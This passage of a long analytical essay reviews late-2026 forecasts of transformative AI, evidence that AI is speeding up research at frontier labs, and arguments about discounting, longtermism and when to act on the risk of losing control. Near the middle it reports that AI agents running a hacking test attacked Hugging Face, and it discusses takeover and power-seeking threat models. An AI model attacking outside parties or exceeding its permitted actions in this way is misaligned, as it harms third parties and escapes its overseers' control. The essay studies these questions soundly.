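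Ord's own distribution is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He keeps it broad because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and because many of those people have broad distributions themselves. He still puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five.

### What changed in November 2026

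On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

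Part of the gap between this forecast and Ord's 2038 comes from their different milestones, since a superhuman AI researcher might exist for years before AI could take over the world. But top-expert-dominating AI is close to what Ord means by transformative AI, and his interval implies only a 10% chance of that before about 2029. The forecasts therefore still conflict over the same few years, though Ord wrote his eight months earlier.

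The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks inside the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

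The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. When the researchers included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. They suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

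If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the figure the AI Futures Project adopted. Even Kokotajlo's August model put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. If progress runs at 1.4 times its old rate instead, the same calculation gives about 1.3 times. That would have surprised few people, since the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

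Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and did so. This keeps readers from being misled about how much is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the assessment took place as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, which gave the company a financial interest in what became public.

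If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. AI capability grows through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally,

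rate of discovery ∝ √(research work × experimental computing power).

With computing power fixed, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much research work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up requires roughly ten times today's research work. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and the two figures may be close partly by luck, since people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. If the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

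The AI Futures Project reached its new dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. Among runs of the group's full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when the group also required AI's effect to have been only 1.2 in May. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, so an error in its figures could shift several of these dates in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

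### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish their own figures. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how far AI has automated the company's research. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records, and used Claude both to study how staff did them and to grade the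 level of automation. Claude's grading of its own contribution is weak evidence, but a steady bias is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

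These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much sooner the next model will arrive. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them because research has many bottlenecks, and its staff still decide which ideas to pursue. The volume of code is a poor guide to overall progress for the same reason. When Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that researchers' total output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the modelling.

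### Who has been right so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

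Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

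Cotra had a similar experience. In January 2026 she guessed that the best model's time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within two months, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The confidence interval was wide, from about 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the model.

This record makes Ord's appeal to expert disagreement less persuasive. If some forecasters have repeatedly been closer to the truth, their views should count for more than those of people whose forecasts have repeatedly been too slow. But Todd scored mostly benchmarks and revenue over a short period, when progress happened to be fast. He and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. A good record on benchmarks doesn't show that someone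 can predict when AI will change the world. *AI 2027*, which many people considered wild, predicted faster progress than occurred, and in August its authors judged that reality was moving 70–90% as fast as their scenario.

### What "longer-term" now means

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has pointed out, in an argument Ord summarises in his Forethought essay, that even "long" timelines to human-level AI have become short. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant 10 to 20 years, and people who held one argued for starting work immediately because preparation could take that long. People with long timelines thought human-level AI was more than 30 years away, and perhaps not coming this century, so work on controlling it would be premature. Now short timelines are under five years, and many people who defend long ones expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. The average forecast on Metaculus, a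 prediction site, fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years.

People still call loss of control "longer-term", but the date they mean has moved by decades. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whom others cite as a leading defender of long timelines, has a median of 2040 for full automation. That is well within 25 years, the horizon beyond which Etzioni, in 2016, thought AI not worth attention. People who call loss of control "longer-term" today may be right if they mean that it is further off than mass unemployment, but the argument that it lies beyond any sensible planning period has lost most of its support.

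### The case for later dates

Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off explosive progress within three years just by using a fixed stock of computers more efficiently. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that the feedback loop would continue for long. Both agree that even Erdil's lower figure is high enough to warrant a serious plan.

Others expect the delay to come after the technology works. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method is quick compared with building reliable products around it, and organisations take longer still to rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned whole plants. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals,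 safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge throughout and to spend more of their working time supervising AI.

Their view has held up well for the economy as a whole, where AI's effects on output and employment are still small despite the leap in capabilities. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) describes a similar view among people who worry little about catastrophe, many of whom now expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. AI companies are the exception because they can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for customers or regulators, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that they do. A dangerous system could therefore emerge inside an AI company while slower adopters, such as hospitals, were still deciding how to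 use its predecessor.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that the companies are on the right path. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), written in September, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that it may be impossible. If it is possible, he thinks it is many key innovations away and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will work out the missing innovations themselves as an old science-fiction theme that lets people avoid technical detail.

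METR's findings two months later count against that dismissal, since they suggest AI is already speeding up its own development considerably. But they don't show that it will find whatever ideas are still missing. Newport doesn't list the innovations he has in mind, which makes his claim hard to test. The best evidence against him comes from mathematics, where Todd says AI has solved hundreds of important open problems, showing that it can find answers people didn't already know.

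In an interview recorded in July for 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but that it could easily be more than a decade away. He gave three reasons it might take that long. First, AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more abilities remain to be tested. Second, computing power can't keep growing as fast once companies have shifted most available chips to AI. Third, the recent leaps have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and a model can practise millions of times. To learn to run a profitable café that way, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

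Progress in mathematics since then fits this last point and the opposite view equally well, because proofs are among the easiest things to check. Much of METR's evidence also came from tasks with clear answers. Ord's doubts about AI research itself have held up less well. He argued that coding might not be the bottleneck, since researchers also have to choose experiments and invent concepts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still choose which ideas to pursue, so the ability that Ord considers decisive remains largely untested at full scale. The evidence since July probably justifies an earlier median than 2038, but it doesn't rule out his later dates.

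### From capability to losing control

The chance of losing control of AI by a given year is roughly the chance that dangerous AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that people lose control of it if it does. A forecast of when AI could escape control covers only the first of these. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 2% chance of losing control after that, and another gives 20% and 30%. The first person expects dangerous AI much sooner, but the second person's estimates imply a higher risk of losing control by 2030, 6% against 1.2%.

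AI can progress quickly while the present danger stays low, at least for a while. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines the company's August report, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

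Control could also be lost at more than one moment. Mowshowitz distinguishes three dates: when AI gains a capability, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return), and when anyone could see that AI was in charge. The point of no return could pass unnoticed. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which is a much stronger claim than any forecast of when AI will automate research.

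The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument for catastrophe holds that by 2070 powerful AI agents will be feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. It also holds that some of the dangerous ones will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that this will be a catastrophe. The forecasts above are mainly relevant to the first of these claims. Even if superintelligence arrived next year, that would not change whether the others are true.

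The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the step about seeking power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he grants that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim still, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

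Thorstad accepts that training can give AI goals slightly different from the ones its designers intended. A machine that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned in this sense, but not dangerous. He argues that the usual examples of training gone wrong involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, and that language models understand far more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also denies that mathematical theorems about power-seeking show that misaligned AI would be dangerous. The best-known of them aims to show that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open, which is very different from seizing control of the world.

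His objection is strong against anyone who treats power-seeking as a near-certain consequence of intelligence, but it gives much less reason for confidence that advanced AI will be safe. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it will do with real tools and a target to meet. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport blames OpenAI for removing restrictions and containing the agents poorly, and the attack was not an attempt at world domination. But a system that can explain why an attack is wrong can still carry one out.

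Erdil and Kokotajlo similarly disagree about how much we can infer from current AIs, which are mostly pleasant to deal with, about later ones that outnumber and outthink people. Thorstad's argument also doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any machine to seek power.

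## How much distance in time should lower a risk's priority

Two people can agree about when dangerous AI will probably arrive and still disagree about how much it matters today. One may treat a death in 2046 as equal to a death this year, while the other counts it for half as much. Economists make such comparisons with a sum:

expected loss = Σ pₜ × Dₜ × 1/(1 + d)ᵗ

Here pₜ is the probability that the harm happens t years from now, Dₜ is the damage it would do, and d is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future harm counts for less than the same harm today. Adding up the results for every future year gives one figure for each problem, and the problem with the larger figure is more serious. For loss of control, the probabilities combine a forecaster's probability distribution for when dangerous AI will arrive with the chance that people lose control once it exists.

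### What discounting does to the ranking

The last part of the formula shrinks slowly at first and then sharply. It leaves a future harm with the following share of its present weight.

| Discount rate | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

Suppose there is a 5% chance that loss of control will kill a billion people. Without discounting, the expected loss is 50 million deaths. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it is 43 million if the danger is five years away, 28 million if it is 20 years away and 2.6 million if it is a century away. A present problem that was certain to kill 10 million people would rank below loss of control in the first two cases and above it in the third.

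Over two decades, a 3% annual discount rate reduces the expected loss by less than half. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of two, so discounting alone will rarely change the risk's ranking if superintelligence arrives that soon, though it could easily do so if arrival is a century away.

This holds only if the discount rate is moderate. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of 33% a year, compared with about 5% in models of whole economies. At 33%, a harm 20 years away would keep only 0.3% of its weight. But a government that used this rate would also give little priority to pensions or flood defences, so few people would defend it as a guide to policy.

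### Three reasons for discounting

People discount the future partly because they expect to be richer. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, accept this reason for discounting money, because an extra pound matters less to someone who is richer. They point out that pain and joy don't work this way, since torture hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. Growing wealth can therefore justify discounting lost wages but not lost lives. It is also a poor reason to discount a catastrophe that would leave people destitute.

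Another reason to discount a distant harm is that it may never happen. The formula already includes this uncertainty in pₜ, so raising the discount rate for it as well would count it twice. The rate can properly include the chance that some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, strikes first and leaves nobody for AI to harm.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, a purely selfish person discounts the future by the yearly risk of dying plus the yearly risk of human extinction. Someone who cares about descendants can largely ignore the first risk, because children outlive their parents, but not the second, because extinction would kill the descendants too. People who learn that extinction is more likely therefore become more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it. This may explain some neglect of the risk, but it does little to justify it. If people discount by 3% a year for other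 reasons, a rise in extinction risk from 0.1% to 1% a year makes extinction ten times as likely in any given year but reduces the value of a steady future by less than a quarter.

The third reason, pure time preference, is caring less about something simply because it happens later. Greaves and colleagues reject it with an example. Suppose you can save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years, and nothing else depends on your choice. They think you should clearly save the two. At a pure rate of 3% a year, you would have to save the one unless the later group had at least 15 people.

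Some people defend pure time preference on democratic grounds, since voters are impatient and governments are supposed to serve them. Others appeal to special ties, because most people feel they owe more to their own children than to strangers in the 23rd century. But special ties give no reason to count a stranger's death in 2040 for less than a stranger's death today. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) raises a more modest possibility, that we should give the very distant future less weight because we know so little about its moral value. That is reasonable for the year 5000, but it hardly applies to the next 20 years, when most of the people at risk will be people alive now.

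### Whose losses count

Greaves and colleagues defend strong longtermism, the view that in many situations the most important feature of an action is its effect on the long-run future, even if "long-run" means more than a century from now. They start with an estimate they consider cautious. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, over 10,000 times the number alive today.

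The effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable so far ahead. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is one such hole, and lasting control by AI systems with bad values is another. They calculate that if £1 billion in grants could cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by just 0.001%, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best short-term charities save about four lives for that sum. However, nobody has shown that £1 billion would achieve the assumed 0.001% reduction.

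On this view, the arrival date has almost no direct effect on priority. Losing control in 2130 would be nearly as bad as losing it in 2030, because almost all of the future would still lie ahead. The view depends heavily on rejecting pure time preference, since discounting at 3% a year makes an endless future as good as the present worth only about 33 present years. It also depends on some large risk that people can reduce. Many longtermists name AI as the leading such risk this century, so doubts about AI takeover weaken the case for longtermism more broadly, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out.

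Other people count only the losses of those now alive, so the date matters a great deal to them. On this view, a catastrophe in a century would deserve little effort, because it would affect only the few of today's children who were still living. A catastrophe in ten years would affect nearly everyone now alive. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur worldwide from all causes in 15 months.

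The sooner superintelligence is expected, the less the dispute over the value of future generations affects whether the risk deserves serious attention. In 2014, someone who expected superintelligence in 2090 had to care about future generations to be very worried about it, whereas someone who now expects it in the early 2030s needs only to care about people who already exist. People who give weight to future generations and people who don't still differ over how much the world should sacrifice to avoid the risk, and they can differ sharply over whether to delay superintelligence.

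### What delay costs people now alive

Counting only existing people doesn't automatically favour caution, because superintelligence might also save their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a superintelligence that went well could cure diseases and reverse ageing. The average person now has about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a chance x of killing everyone would therefore lengthen the average life if

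(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The assumed 1,400 years does most of the work here. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes a launch safer, but some people who might have benefited die before it happens. The best waiting time depends on the initial risk and how fast it falls.

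| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk at start, no discounting | 20% risk, 3% discounting | 50% risk, no discounting | 50% risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Discounting favours delay in this model because the benefits of a successful launch are spread over centuries and lose most of their weight, while the danger of dying at launch is immediate. The effect can reverse if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, since impatient people would want the better life to start soon.

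The model also gives people who want superintelligence quickly a reason to fund safety research. If the initial risk is 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years when risk falls by 10% a year, but 3.9 years when it falls by 50% a year. In a more cautious version, the faster fall also cuts the risk that remains at launch from 21% to 4%. Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system. He leaves out future generations and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

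In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom must answer for his choice to leave out future generations, since policymakers may act on the result. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these odds for a very long life, and argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Another problem is that the formula counts only average lifespan, so it would also justify killing 97% of people if the remaining 3% could then live for 1,400 years.

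The acceptable risk is much lower when the benefit of AI is measured as extra wealth rather than added years of life. In the baseline of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), advanced AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, and a planner who wants the best for society discounts the future at 3%. That planner should accept a one-off extinction risk only below 0.28%. The limit is this low because extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich, whereas Bostrom's simplest model counts every added year of life in full. If nobody could stop AI development, the same planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption each year to avoid the danger, even if its probability were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates.

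Bostrom's waiting times also depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this as the central unknown in a model of an AI company that has a year before a rival catches up. The company runs a 75% risk of catastrophe if it develops AI at full speed. It could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow its original development path with the larger stock of computers it would have by then. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk would fall to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a figure derived from data, but the model shows that a large reduction in risk need not require decades of delay.

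### Why a higher risk isn't always more worth reducing

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that a higher risk of extinction doesn't always make extinction more worth preventing, even for someone who counts future people in full and doesn't discount. He uses a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r.

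Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk, r, cancels out, so halving it gains half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival is worth only five centuries because the same danger returns every century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries. If people can remove only one percentage point in each case, the effort is worth ten times as much in the safer world, because a high risk that never goes away reduces the value of the future much as a high discount rate does.

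To escape this result, longtermists need what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. If risk eventually falls to 0.1% a century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life when the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 when it lasts ten and only 0.1 when it lasts fifty. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. It makes sense for the one whose danger lasts a weekend to spend heavily on surviving, while the one whose danger lasts a year will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

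Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. New technology has so far raised the risk, and later technology will be even more powerful. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but natural risks are a small part of the total. Ord puts them at one in 10,000 this century, and risks of every kind at one in six. Thorstad thinks the best argument for a time of perils is that richer societies will spend more on safety. But that argument depends on risk coming mainly from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology.

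He deliberately leaves aside the most important possibility here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. People might face the danger of losing control only once. A superintelligence that stayed under control might also help them prevent pandemics and wars. It might equally give governments new weapons, so keeping it under control wouldn't guarantee a safe future. The claim that superintelligence deserves overwhelming priority therefore depends partly on an optimistic forecast of what happens if people keep control.

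Without that forecast, reducing extinction risk is still a priority, though a more ordinary one. Cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, or ten years for everyone on Earth, which few policies could achieve.

### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, answers that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Anyone who dismisses a risk to the whole species therefore needs much stronger evidence than someone who only wants it investigated. Courts similarly place most of the burden of proof on prosecutors, because convicting an innocent person is the worse error.

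Price takes his rough upper limit on acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every ten million flights. He contrasts this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100.

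The aviation figure doesn't fully apply to AI, because passengers choose to fly and the world can learn from each crash. The level of risk that is too high to accept may also differ from the level that justifies study. Setting the bar so low also invites the problem known as Pascal's mugging, in which anyone could demand attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on experts, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That answer works for AI, but it makes the argument depend more on the experts' estimates and less on the low bar.

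*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026) applies a much stricter test, that the risk be near-term, and argues that AI still meets it. Chappell writes that people will probably build superintelligence eventually, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that AI deserves urgent investigation and precautions, as does any credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment.

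Readers replying to the post disputed almost every step. One argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade should start well below 1%, since there are so many decades, and that language models lack abilities superintelligence would need. The reader added that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated hopes for Charles Babbage's planned computer, and that the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell answered that decades of surprising progress deserve a higher estimate than randomly chosen ones, and that a 1% chance is compatible with expecting progress to stall. Even Ord's broad forecast for transformative AI is well above 1%.

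Another reader complained that nobody can refute such a small probability. If superintelligence hasn't arrived in ten years, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it a 0.002% chance can both claim to have been right. This is true of any single forecast, but others can check the record of a forecaster who makes many predictions.

The objections about what to do are harder to dismiss. The first critic also argued that AI risk already gets plenty of attention from companies and governments, and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. The claim about attention looks weak for research, since *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. No probability estimate can settle whether early research is useful. Chappell argues only against people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing, and leaves open what form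 the response should take.

### The claims of people already harmed

Comparing expected losses leaves out much of the reason many people put present harms first. The Australian government wronged the welfare recipients it billed under Robodebt, and it owed them repayment. It would have owed them just as much if a far greater danger had been approaching, because a claim of this kind doesn't depend on repayment being the best use of the money.

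How a harm is spread across people can also matter. Some philosophers ask who would have the strongest complaint, and refuse to add up small risks across many people. On that view, a worker certain to lose a livelihood has a stronger complaint than any of a billion people who each face a one-in-a-billion chance of death. The argument favours present harms only if the risk from superintelligence is tiny. If there is a 5% chance that it will kill everyone within ten years, everyone alive, including the worker, has a very serious complaint.

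Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and very poor people have the least to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and the least time to wait for its benefits. Concern for the worst off therefore doesn't automatically favour focusing on present harms. The argument assumes that these people would receive the new treatments, and Bostrom mostly leaves aside who would get the gains.

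The main objection to putting known victims first is that unknown victims are just as real. If a mining company spends its whole safety budget on rescuing trapped miners and none on strengthening its tunnels, more miners will end up trapped, though nobody can say in advance who they will be. There are always present victims of something, so a strict rule of helping them first would leave nothing for prevention.

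The tunnel comparison supports prioritising superintelligence less strongly than it seems to, because engineers know how to strengthen a tunnel, but nobody knows how much a given piece of safety research reduces the chance of losing control. It is also hard to hold officials to account for neglecting people in clear need to protect people who may never be in danger, since decades may pass before anyone can tell whether the choice was right. These are good reasons to compensate people whom AI systems have already wronged, regardless of the forecasts, but they don't show that the rest of the budget should also go to present harms.

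## Starting now or waiting until more is known

A person can rank loss of control above every present harm and still decide to do little about it this year. Work on a distant danger may turn out to address the wrong problem, and the same money might achieve more in ten years, when people understand the danger better. But money spent then might come too late to help. Which consideration matters more depends on the kind of work, how long it takes and when the danger arrives.

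### The case for waiting

The best-known version of the argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he said at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). He accepted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and he didn't mind other people forming committees to study the question, though he didn't want to join one. He thought job losses were much closer. He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years, and suggested that governments might pay people to study. Ten years later, AI's effect on total employment is still hard to detect, so the timing of the nearer problem was also difficult to predict.

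Ng made a better argument than the joke when he said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* discusses this remark (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). Even if a risk is serious, there may be nothing useful to do about it yet.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a full argument for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers and gradual improvement. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars where passengers were waiting, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI running an army could do more damage, but governments already know how to guard against coups by human officers. Hanson concludes that people should deal with most problems as they appear, because controlling a system has usually depended on knowing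 its details, and money invested now will pay for much more analysis later.

He makes an exception for early work if progress is unusually "lumpy", meaning that a few breakthroughs could suddenly lift one system far above the rest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he supposes that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance of its arriving next year is about 1 in 200, which he thinks is high enough to justify doing something. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it might take 10% more or less time than expected, so the chance for next year is practically zero.

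Hanson thinks small advances are far more typical than large ones. The best locomotives improved fairly steadily from about 1800, and in every academic field the most-cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. He put human-level AI at least a century away, so he compared preparing for it in 2019 to founding a research field on nuclear war in the year 1000. Even engineers who analyze everything that could go wrong in a nuclear power plant need a concrete design to start from.

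Hanson also worried that if people call for action too early, later calls will be ignored. Enthusiasts, for example, have been saying for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, and people may ignore them when it finally is. Still, he said that some people should always be asking whether the time has come to work on AI, that between a dozen and a hundred might be enough, and that it might be worth setting up a system to track progress.

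### Whether there will be later chances to step in

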